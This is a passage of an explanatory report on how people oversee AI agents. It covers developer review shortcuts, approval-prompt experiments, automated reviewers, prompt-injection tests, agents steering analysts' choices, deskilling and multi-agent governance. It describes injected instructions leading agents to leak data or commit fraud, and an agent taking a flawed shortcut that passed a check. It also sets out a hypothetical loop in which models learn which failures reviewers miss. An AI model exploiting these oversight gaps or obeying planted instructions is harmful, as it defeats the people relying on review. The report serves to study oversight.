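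A priori control takes place before the agent has a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file of instructions that explained the project to the agent, and called it "the most important asset". Others skipped this step, including one who used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives.

In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out an approach together. Developers questioned draft plans, such as the agent's choice of folder layout. They also split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. When a plan repeatedly misunderstood the task, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code and gave them to the agent to start from. Co-planning took effort, but the developers preferred fixing a design to fixing finished code.

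The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, which means watching an agent work and intervening when necessary. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer had found that agents didn't recover when redirected after going off course, and preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

The developers discussed post hoc review more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when they made decisions. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A review could take several rounds, since an agent that fixes one problem may change something else, and the developer then has to read the code again.

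More recent surveys suggest that live supervision is common. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when needed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% of 203 developers surveyed in August and September 2026 said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. These results may conflict less with the interviews than they seem to. The interviewees gave their agents small tasks, which often finished before there was much to watch, and "when needed" could describe someone who checks the screen only occasionally. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit what their agents do, so many would struggle to reconstruct anything they missed.

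### Shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers take shortcuts when they review finished work. Some treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did. One developer reported looking at the plan and the end result and not caring what happened in between. This is risky because an agent can have a good plan and still carry it out wrongly, as the training coordinator's agent did when it took the addresses from the wrong spreadsheet.

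Developers also treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One told the agent to run the tests and show the results, which were easier to review than the code. Another thought that if people could guarantee good enough tests, nobody would have to look at the code. Good enough tests are hard to guarantee, because a test checks only what somebody thought to test, and an agent that misunderstands the task may write both the wrong code and a test that the code passes.

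Skimming is another shortcut. One developer looked over the names and inputs of each new piece of code and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This works well for finding surplus code, but it is likely to miss a wrong calculation in necessary code.

The most worrying shortcut is trusting the agent more when the work is unfamiliar. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This is the same problem as judging a chat answer by how it reads. Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

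Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these shortcuts as laziness. Developers can't read everything that agents produce, and 69% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Some of the shortcuts are sensible for low-stakes work. But because a shortcut usually gives the right answer, developers get little warning when one fails.

### A correct number from a flawed method

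*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a case where checking the result wasn't enough. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. (Samir Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies aren't fully independent.)

In one task, the agent had to use data from videos to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light near them was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speed in both conditions, then average those speeds across the group. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers were close enough to the known answer to pass.

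When the scientists examined how the agent had done the work, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the flies. This fly had a lot of tracking data and happened to move at close to the group's average speed. With other flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. The method also discarded the differences between flies, so a scientist couldn't have told whether most flies reacted to the light or only a few.

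The same mistake could happen in an office. Suppose an agent has to report average overtime across ten branches but uses only the branch with the most complete records. If that branch is typical this month, the figure will be right, and a manager who checks it against payroll will trust the agent. If the branch is short of staff next month and its overtime doubles, the manager will trust a figure that is wrong for the ten branches as a whole.

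The laboratory was testing agents, so unlike most users, it knew the right answer in advance and had a reason to examine the method even when the answer was right. Somebody analysing new data has no answer to compare with and may find it impractical to read the full record. Passi and Singh mention a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The messages totalled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

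People who know the subject can use checks that take less effort. In another task at the laboratory, the lead researcher looked at a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If the graph doesn't show this, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph can still look normal if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, a common mistake when data move between two programming languages.

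### Do experienced users supervise more selectively, or just less?

Anthropic believes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, because they interrupt agents more often even as they manually approve fewer actions. They may have learned which actions matter and ignore the rest. It is also possible that they got tired of the approval prompts, turned them off, and now interrupt mainly when the agent is slow or has misunderstood them.

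Some evidence suggests that people choose which requests to check closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Most (82.2%) also said they are more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is reasonable if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

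Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the other reading, that people do not supervise selectively. Developers who allowed agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards. If they were supervising selectively, they would be expected to compensate for the added autonomy by checking risky requests more closely or adding safeguards. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers.

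These are correlations from a survey, and approving an action without close review isn't always careless. A request to read a public web page from inside a sandbox, for example, needs little thought. Respondents were least likely to skip close review for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21% often did so) and most likely to skip it for access to the internet and outside tools (36%), which suggests they were somewhat selective. But confidential data can also leave a company through internet access, so 36% is rather high.

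Published usage records can't show whether users who interrupt an agent are stopping its harmful actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and two experienced users each interrupt it 90 times. The first user stops six of the harmful actions. The second interrupts only because the agent is slow or has misunderstood the task, and stops none. Their interruption rates are the same, but they differ in catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops.

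Several observations would help:

- Researchers could plant harmful requests in the work of new and experienced users and compare their catch rates. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used paid testers rather than people working on their own projects.
- Builders could measure how long users take to answer each type of prompt. A selective user should spend longer on a request to delete a database than on one to list some files.
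- They could follow the same people from their first session onwards, to separate the effect of experience from the kind of person who becomes a heavy user.
- They could check whether people set up a sandbox or backups before they turn off the prompts, or just turn them off.

Developers seem to supervise agents selectively, more to get the work they want than to prevent harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers' top three reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky command, though such commands may also be rarer. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers who did.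 Reading the code won't reveal some mistaken actions, such as copying a file to the wrong place.

### Beyond software

Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming. The fruit-fly laboratory was also testing coding agents. Software accounted for almost half of the actions in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, whereas programmers can run code to see whether it works.

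Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has a little more on other professions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which the share spent on writing documents and analysing data grew from about 10% to 20%. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software. Claude inferred people's occupations from the sessions and judged who had made each decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody checks afterwards how the work was done, as the fly case shows.

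The study provides much less evidence about whether users checked the work. It reports that people outside software achieved "verified success" in about 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software jobs. But a user's statement that the work succeeded can count as verification. If a lawyer accepts a contract summary with a missing clause and thanks Claude for it, the session could therefore count as a verified success. This is a fair measure of whether users got what they wanted, but not of how well they checked it.

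Programmers' habits may also be riskier in an office. A programmer who doesn't watch what the agent does can still catch many mistakes when reviewing the code, but an email the agent has sent usually gets no such review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of the programmers said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. An agent would need that access for a job like the training coordinator's.

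## How well do human reviewers perform?

Usage records don't show how often reviewers catch harmful actions, but researchers can measure this by planting a harmful action and seeing who stops it. This method works well for an action like a command that deletes a database, but less well for the rest of a reviewer's job, which includes forming her own view when an agent recommends one of several reasonable options and maintaining the skills she needs to do so.

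### Catching a dangerous action

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had been changed, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

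The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
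| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column shows how often the testers caught what auto mode missed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. This result is not encouraging, though it rests on only six commands.

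Testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' late rate is barely above the 3% of all commands that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

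The 13.6% may well not hold for other people. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to remove most of its prompts, so a low human score suited the company. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic didn't publish the commands with the results, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also didn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, and someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get about the same score.

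Even if developers were four times as careful with their own files as the testers were, they would catch about 54% of such commands, still well below 89%. But the comparison covers only commands whose danger is visible in the prompt, so it excludes cases like the training coordinator's misdirected email.

### Real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

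This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky, as Anthropic advises. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which contain a serious incident. If the software flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto ones, including all those with incidents, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its software flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

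Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic, though neither compared it with people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The test does show that an automated reviewer can improve within weeks once someone finds its mistakes, which is hard to achieve with a thousand human reviewers.

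Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios in which outside text contained instructions for an agent to take actions such as leaking data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models with no reviewer at all, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The reviewer made more difference for OpenAI's model, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without it. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent tests. By a common statistical rule of thumb, having no failures on 72 scenarios is still compatible with failing on up to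 about 4% of new ones.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that 11% of dangerous actions went unstopped in the experiment, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files using a second package before it runs the tests. The second package is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. Auto mode is stricter about packages that a project doesn't already list, which might stop this attack, but developers add new packages all the time.

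A human reviewer would do no better, because the command looks like routine setup and a developer following the same instructions might well type it herself. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also plans to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That seems the right response to the experiment, because limiting an agent's access protects files even if the reviewer, human or not, approves a harmful command.

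### Keeping an independent judgement

The right response to a dangerous command is to refuse it, but much professional work consists of choices that have no single right answer. Firms tend to assume that people still make these choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumed division of labor, in which the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

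In the experiment behind that article, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested whether this is true. They asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it. All the analysts had experience in causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing caused another. They worked with Claude Code and had to make four choices along the way:

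- how to measure productivity, for instance by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar spent, as Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes
- how to compare farms inside and outside the programme
- whether to cover all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled
- how to weight the data

Both options were reasonable each time, but such choices can determine the result. If the advice raised yields by 5% and costs by 6%, the programme would look like a success measured by yield per hectare and a slight failure measured by yield per dollar.

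For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The researchers told the agents to make the best honest case for their option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would mean it had no influence. The rate varied little, from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

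Some of the analysts took a side before the agent argued for one. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The earlier result may therefore not simply reflect a lack of strong views among the analysts.

### Were the analysts persuaded or did they just go along?

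Neither option was wrong, so the 86% isn't an error rate. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* fairly objects that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual independence. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

The coin flip weakens this defence. If an agent can usually persuade an analyst to choose whichever option it favours, its success is weak evidence that the option is better. An analyst who had heard the best case for both might have been harder to persuade. This may not matter much for a single evaluation, but a second analyst whose agent has the same preferences will tend to make the same choices, and the firm will then think that two people have independently confirmed the result. The same could happen across a research field if most teams use the same model.

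The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid notes that an unadjusted analysis gave p = 0.037, and that both tests were one-tailed, which makes them easier to pass. The experiment had 50 participants, too few to tell whether the effect was real.

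According to Obozrevatel, the researchers' explanation is that by this point the analysts had numbers and a target to compare them with (a rise in productivity of 3% to 4%). This suggests that a clear standard, agreed in advance, limits an agent's influence. But the earlier choices had helped produce those numbers. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the agents' four assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation mainly through the method.

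### What the analysts said afterwards

In this experiment, the analysts' answers would have misled a manager who asked whether they had exercised their own judgement. Most analysts accurately remembered the choices they had made, and 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had about as much influence on analysts who felt that the recommendation was theirs as on those who credited the agent with the leading role.

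The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. They were asked for reasons, and a good reason is good no matter who thought of it first. Still, an auditor who reads such a justification a year later will find a competent explanation in the analyst's name and no sign that a coin flip lay behind it.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure their influence. They also tested only one task, in one profession, with one model (Claude Opus 4.8). The researchers work for Anthropic or its fellowship programme, but this result seems unlikely to help sell Claude.

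The study also doesn't show how the analysts would have done alone. Eleven others did the task without an agent, and Mediafax reports that six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Their median time was also longer, at 90 minutes against 65. But these eleven had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent improved the work. Leaving it out would be equally unfair, because an analyst who adopts an agent's sound method may well produce a better report than one who picks a bad method alone.

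### Does expertise help?

The analysts were experienced, and some older research also suggests that experience offers little protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, while most of the agents denied it and gave professional reasons for their valuations. In another study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting the difficult cancers when they used the software.

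Expertise seems more useful when an agent's work can be plainly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test, but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and finished less as a result. The evidence is only suggestive because the sample was small, and having to think aloud may have made participants more careful than usual. Still, it fits the analysts' experiment quite well, since an expert can recognise an invalid method but has no error to catch when the agent steers her from one valid method to another.

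People without expertise can be just as confident in their answers. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions. When the AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people's accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence in their answers nearly doubled.

### Keeping the skill to judge

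All these experiments lasted a few hours at most. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over the longer term, "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skill to people who delegate to agents and so spend less time looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting what they read. Beginners may never acquire these skills.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that didn't exist in the process plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train models on how people react to the models' output. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success, the next model learns to write plans that are pleasant to skim, which makes the next reviewer less careful. A model might even learn which failures reviewers tend to miss. The researchers present the loop as a possibility and don't claim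 that anyone has observed it in full.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while the user of an agent is asked to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because fast progress also means that agents make fewer of the mistakes people struggle to catch.

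Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired reviewer has to read the explanation too, and that it can raise her trust in a wrong answer. The analysts' experiment supports them, since the agents explained their preferences honestly and well, and the analysts repeated those explanations.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view, held by some, that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems come to share human goals more reliably. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that the law requires oversight now, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. These arguments support the need for human oversight but don't show that people will be good at it.

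The main weakness of the argument is its evidence. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' complaints about boredom and on early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that a lawyer who reviews an agent's contracts for two years gets worse at reviewing contracts. They also combine several problems that need different solutions. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within one session, so it presumably came from tiredness or boredom. The testers probably recovered from that by the next morning, but regaining lost skill would take longer.

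### Evidence on skill loss

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. (Tamkin also worked on the analysts' experiment.) On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant also didn't make its users significantly faster.

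People who handed the whole task to the assistant tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better. The researchers didn't assign these approaches, so better learners may have asked better questions. The experiment covered a single session with people learning something new, and used a chat assistant rather than an agent. It supports the claim that beginners may not develop the skill, but it isn't evidence that experts lose it.

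The best-known evidence on experts comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared results over time and was not an experiment, so heavier workloads or different patients could explain some of the drop. The finding also may not apply to tasks such as reading a contract, which takes a different skill from spotting growths on a live video.

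Some evidence, however, suggests that practising with AI can improve people's unaided work. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who practised with the tool put in less effort but later wrote better letters without it. The researchers think that people learned from the examples the tool produced. A trainee who carefully reads many decent contracts drafted by an agent might learn in the same way.

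Mitchell and colleagues are probably right that people lose something when they use AI to avoid thinking about a task, but it is much less clear that overseeing an agent has this effect by itself. Reviewers get practice when they work through the agent's reasoning, but not when they approve its work without reading it. Nobody seems to have followed office workers for long enough to see which is more common or how quickly skills fade.

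### Trials of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support reviewers, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also recommend giving the reviewing to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. Few of these measures have been tested in trials where office workers supervised agents, so most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks.

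In the most relevant trial, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than with designs that showed a suggestion and an explanation. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that sells AI tools has little commercial reason to add such steps, and an employer who adds them can expect complaints.

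Stating a view first may not be enough against an agent that argues back. In the analysts' experiment, people who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Since the agent was equally likely to agree or disagree with them, they chose its option about 77% of the time overall, a bit less than the 86% for all decisions. Having a view seems to have helped slightly, although people with views may also have known more. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, asking for the expert's opinion first, having the agent argue for both options, and deciding in advance which choices people must make themselves. Having the agent argue for both options looks the most promising, because the analysts only heard the full case for one.

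Breaks would probably help people review approval prompts, but Anthropic's experiment suggests the benefit is limited. Even early in their sessions, the testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands. If a break only makes a reviewer as alert as she was at the start, she would still catch no more than 17% on a similar test. Showing reviewers fewer prompts, each with enough information to judge it, addresses more of the problem than giving them breaks between hundreds of uninformative ones.

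Employers can measure how alert their own reviewers are. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as airport security software shows screeners pictures of weapons in harmless bags. An accounts department could add a few false invoices each month to the ones its agent has prepared for approval. A clerk who misses most of them may need a break, a different task or more training. She also learns how well she is doing, which she never learns from ordinary approvals.

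Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge staff rather than improve the checks. Clerks would also learn to recognize planted invoices and start looking for those, so somebody has to keep inventing new mistakes that resemble the agent's real ones.

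## How is oversight organised when many agents run at once?

The training coordinator had one agent and could choose to watch it. Suppose her company now runs twenty, which take bookings, chase invoices, order bandages and answer customers. Several work at the same time, some start at 3 a.m., and some get their instructions from another agent. No single user can follow all this, so the company has to divide the supervision among several people and a lot of software.

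Most organisations don't yet run many agents at once. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, in which 12% of respondents reported scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering.

### Why one supervisor isn't enough

Suppose each of the twenty agents takes 50 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each action. Together the agents would take 1,000 actions an hour, which would take about 5.6 hours to review. The company would need six reviewers working almost without a break. One person could keep up with three agents but not four.

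Banking Dive, a trade publication, reports that McKinsey expects one bank employee to supervise 20 to 30 agents. At the same pace, the employee would have 2.4 to 3.6 seconds for each action, so McKinsey presumably doesn't expect them to look at each one.

A sandbox reduces the number of approvals needed. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, 7.2% went beyond the sandbox and needed approval. At that rate, the twenty agents would produce 72 prompts an hour. Answering them would take only 24 minutes, but a prompt would arrive every 50 seconds on average, often about a different task from the last one.

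Scheduled agents are also harder to oversee because they can run when nobody is available to approve their actions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a user can set an agent to run at fixed times and share it with the whole organisation, and other software can start it too. By default, these agents ask for approval before they change anything, but whoever builds the agent can alter this setting. A builder who schedules an agent for 3 a.m. has an obvious reason to remove the approval step, because otherwise the agent will wait until someone is awake to respond.

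Agents also pass mistakes to one another. Suppose one agent reads customers' emails and updates the bookings spreadsheet, a second sends confirmations based on the spreadsheet, and a third orders supplies. If the first cancels the wrong course, the second will tell twelve people not to come and the third will cancel the bandages. A reviewer who checks the second or third agent's work against the spreadsheet will find nothing wrong. Zhu and Cai conclude that dividing work among agents lets them specialise but adds cost and correlated failures. They also point out that the technical standards for connecting agents don't show whether one agent should trust another.

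### What organisations use instead

Cloud companies now sell controls for overseeing many agents at once. Microsoft offers Entra Agent ID, which manages agents' identities, and Agent 365, an administrator console that became generally available in May 2026 (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026, *What's New in Agent 365*). Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes similar controls, and much of the set was generally available by late July, according to Sean Mitchell (2026) in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*. These descriptions come from the sellers, so they are good evidence of what administrators can set up but not of how well it works.

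The most basic failure is a forgotten agent that keeps running after the employee who built it has left. A register lists an organisation's agents, with details such as who owns them and what data they can access. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, introduced one in April, partly so that teams could find existing agents instead of rebuilding them. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose, and an owner, who handles its technical upkeep. The sponsor should confirm every six to twelve months that the agent is still needed. Microsoft's software can also transfer sponsorship automatically when a sponsor leaves, though the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent.

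A register doesn't help with agents that staff install on their own computers without telling anyone. Agent 365 has a tool for finding these, but in May it was still a preview for Windows and initially covered only one agent, OpenClaw.

If twenty agents share an account and one deletes a customer's record, the log will show the account but not which agent did it, and an administrator can't cut off that agent without stopping them all. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems. Restricting what each identity can access limits the damage if an agent makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction. Google Cloud blocks all connections unless a policy allows them, and Microsoft can grant access that expires.

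Somebody has to decide what access is appropriate, as with file permissions for assistants. Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be risky together. An agent that reads medical notes and an agent that emails customers may both be fine, but a company may not want one agent to do both in the same task. Google's customers can write rules against such combinations in plain language.

Central logs help an investigator follow a mistake from one agent to the next. In Google's system, agents' traffic passes through a gateway that keeps its own record, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on what an agent wrote about its work. Agent 365 maps which agents are connected, but the map might not help with the bookings agents, because they affect each other only through a shared spreadsheet.

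Spending limits stop an agent that gets stuck repeating the same step. According to an interview in McKinsey Quarterly, an agent that decides for itself which tools to call, and for how long, has no fixed limit on what a task can cost. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93% of respondents to one of its surveys had exceeded their AI budgets. Google Cloud lets customers set shared budgets for tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for. OpenAI lets administrators limit usage in ChatGPT Enterprise, and group managers can approve or refuse requests for more. A spending limit also works as a crude time limit, but it is a poor safeguard against harm because deleting a customer database may cost less than summarising it.

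Alerts help people notice failures sooner. Microsoft suggests alerts for spikes in an agent's requests, sign-ins from unfamiliar places and unexpected changes to its permissions. These should catch a hijacked agent, but probably not the coordinator's email to York, which went out through the usual account to about the expected number of people.

An alert can also reach several people who each assume someone else is handling it. Escalating it to a named person prevents this. In Agent 365, an administrator who sees a warning can block the agent or pass the case to the security team. The right person depends on the problem, since a security analyst can recognise stolen credentials but wouldn't know that the York course hadn't moved.

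The last control is an emergency stop, for when an agent has to stop immediately or a fault may affect many agents. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to stop one agent, all agents built from the same template, or every agent identity in the organisation. Stopping every agent identity takes three policies, which cover agents with their own identities, agents with user accounts, and people who sign in to agents. Microsoft recommends first running these policies in a mode that reports what they would block, so an organisation should do this before an emergency.

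Even the widest stop misses some older agents that don't have agent identities, so an administrator has to find and stop them separately. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may cause other features to fail silently and may lead teams to build agents under generic identities, which are harder to spot. If an agent is stopped halfway through a payment run, somebody also has to work out which suppliers it has already paid.

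### What oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that handles a customer service task in banking, and tokens for 20% to 25%. When agents open accounts for new customers, McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10% to 20% of the runs.

These figures exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so they don't mean that oversight makes up three quarters of the agent's total cost. McKinsey also says that tasks like writing code have much higher token costs. It is a consultancy that advises companies on using agents, and it doesn't explain how it reached the figures, so they are best treated as an informed estimate for one kind of work.

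A rough calculation suggests how much checking this pays for. In another McKinsey example, an agent that opens accounts for 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000. Each extra customer costs about $2, of which oversight would be about $1.40 to $1.50. If experts review 10% to 20% of the runs, that leaves $7 to $15 for each review, or 7 to 15 minutes of an expert's time at an assumed rate of $60 an hour. The calculation combines figures for agents that may differ, but this is a believable amount of time for checking one bank customer, and far more than 20 seconds.

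Agents can save money even after the cost of oversight is included. In McKinsey's illustration of the full account-opening process, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. Oversight is the largest variable cost, so a manager who wants to save more will look there. Halving it would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about an eighth at most. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person, which is sensible if the cases really are simpler. But an organisation can produce the same saving on paper by raising the threshold for review, without making the cases any simpler.

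### When each step looks acceptable

Two incidents from 2026 show what reviewers can miss even when they check every action or every agent. Both involved internal or test systems, so they don't show how common such incidents are in offices.

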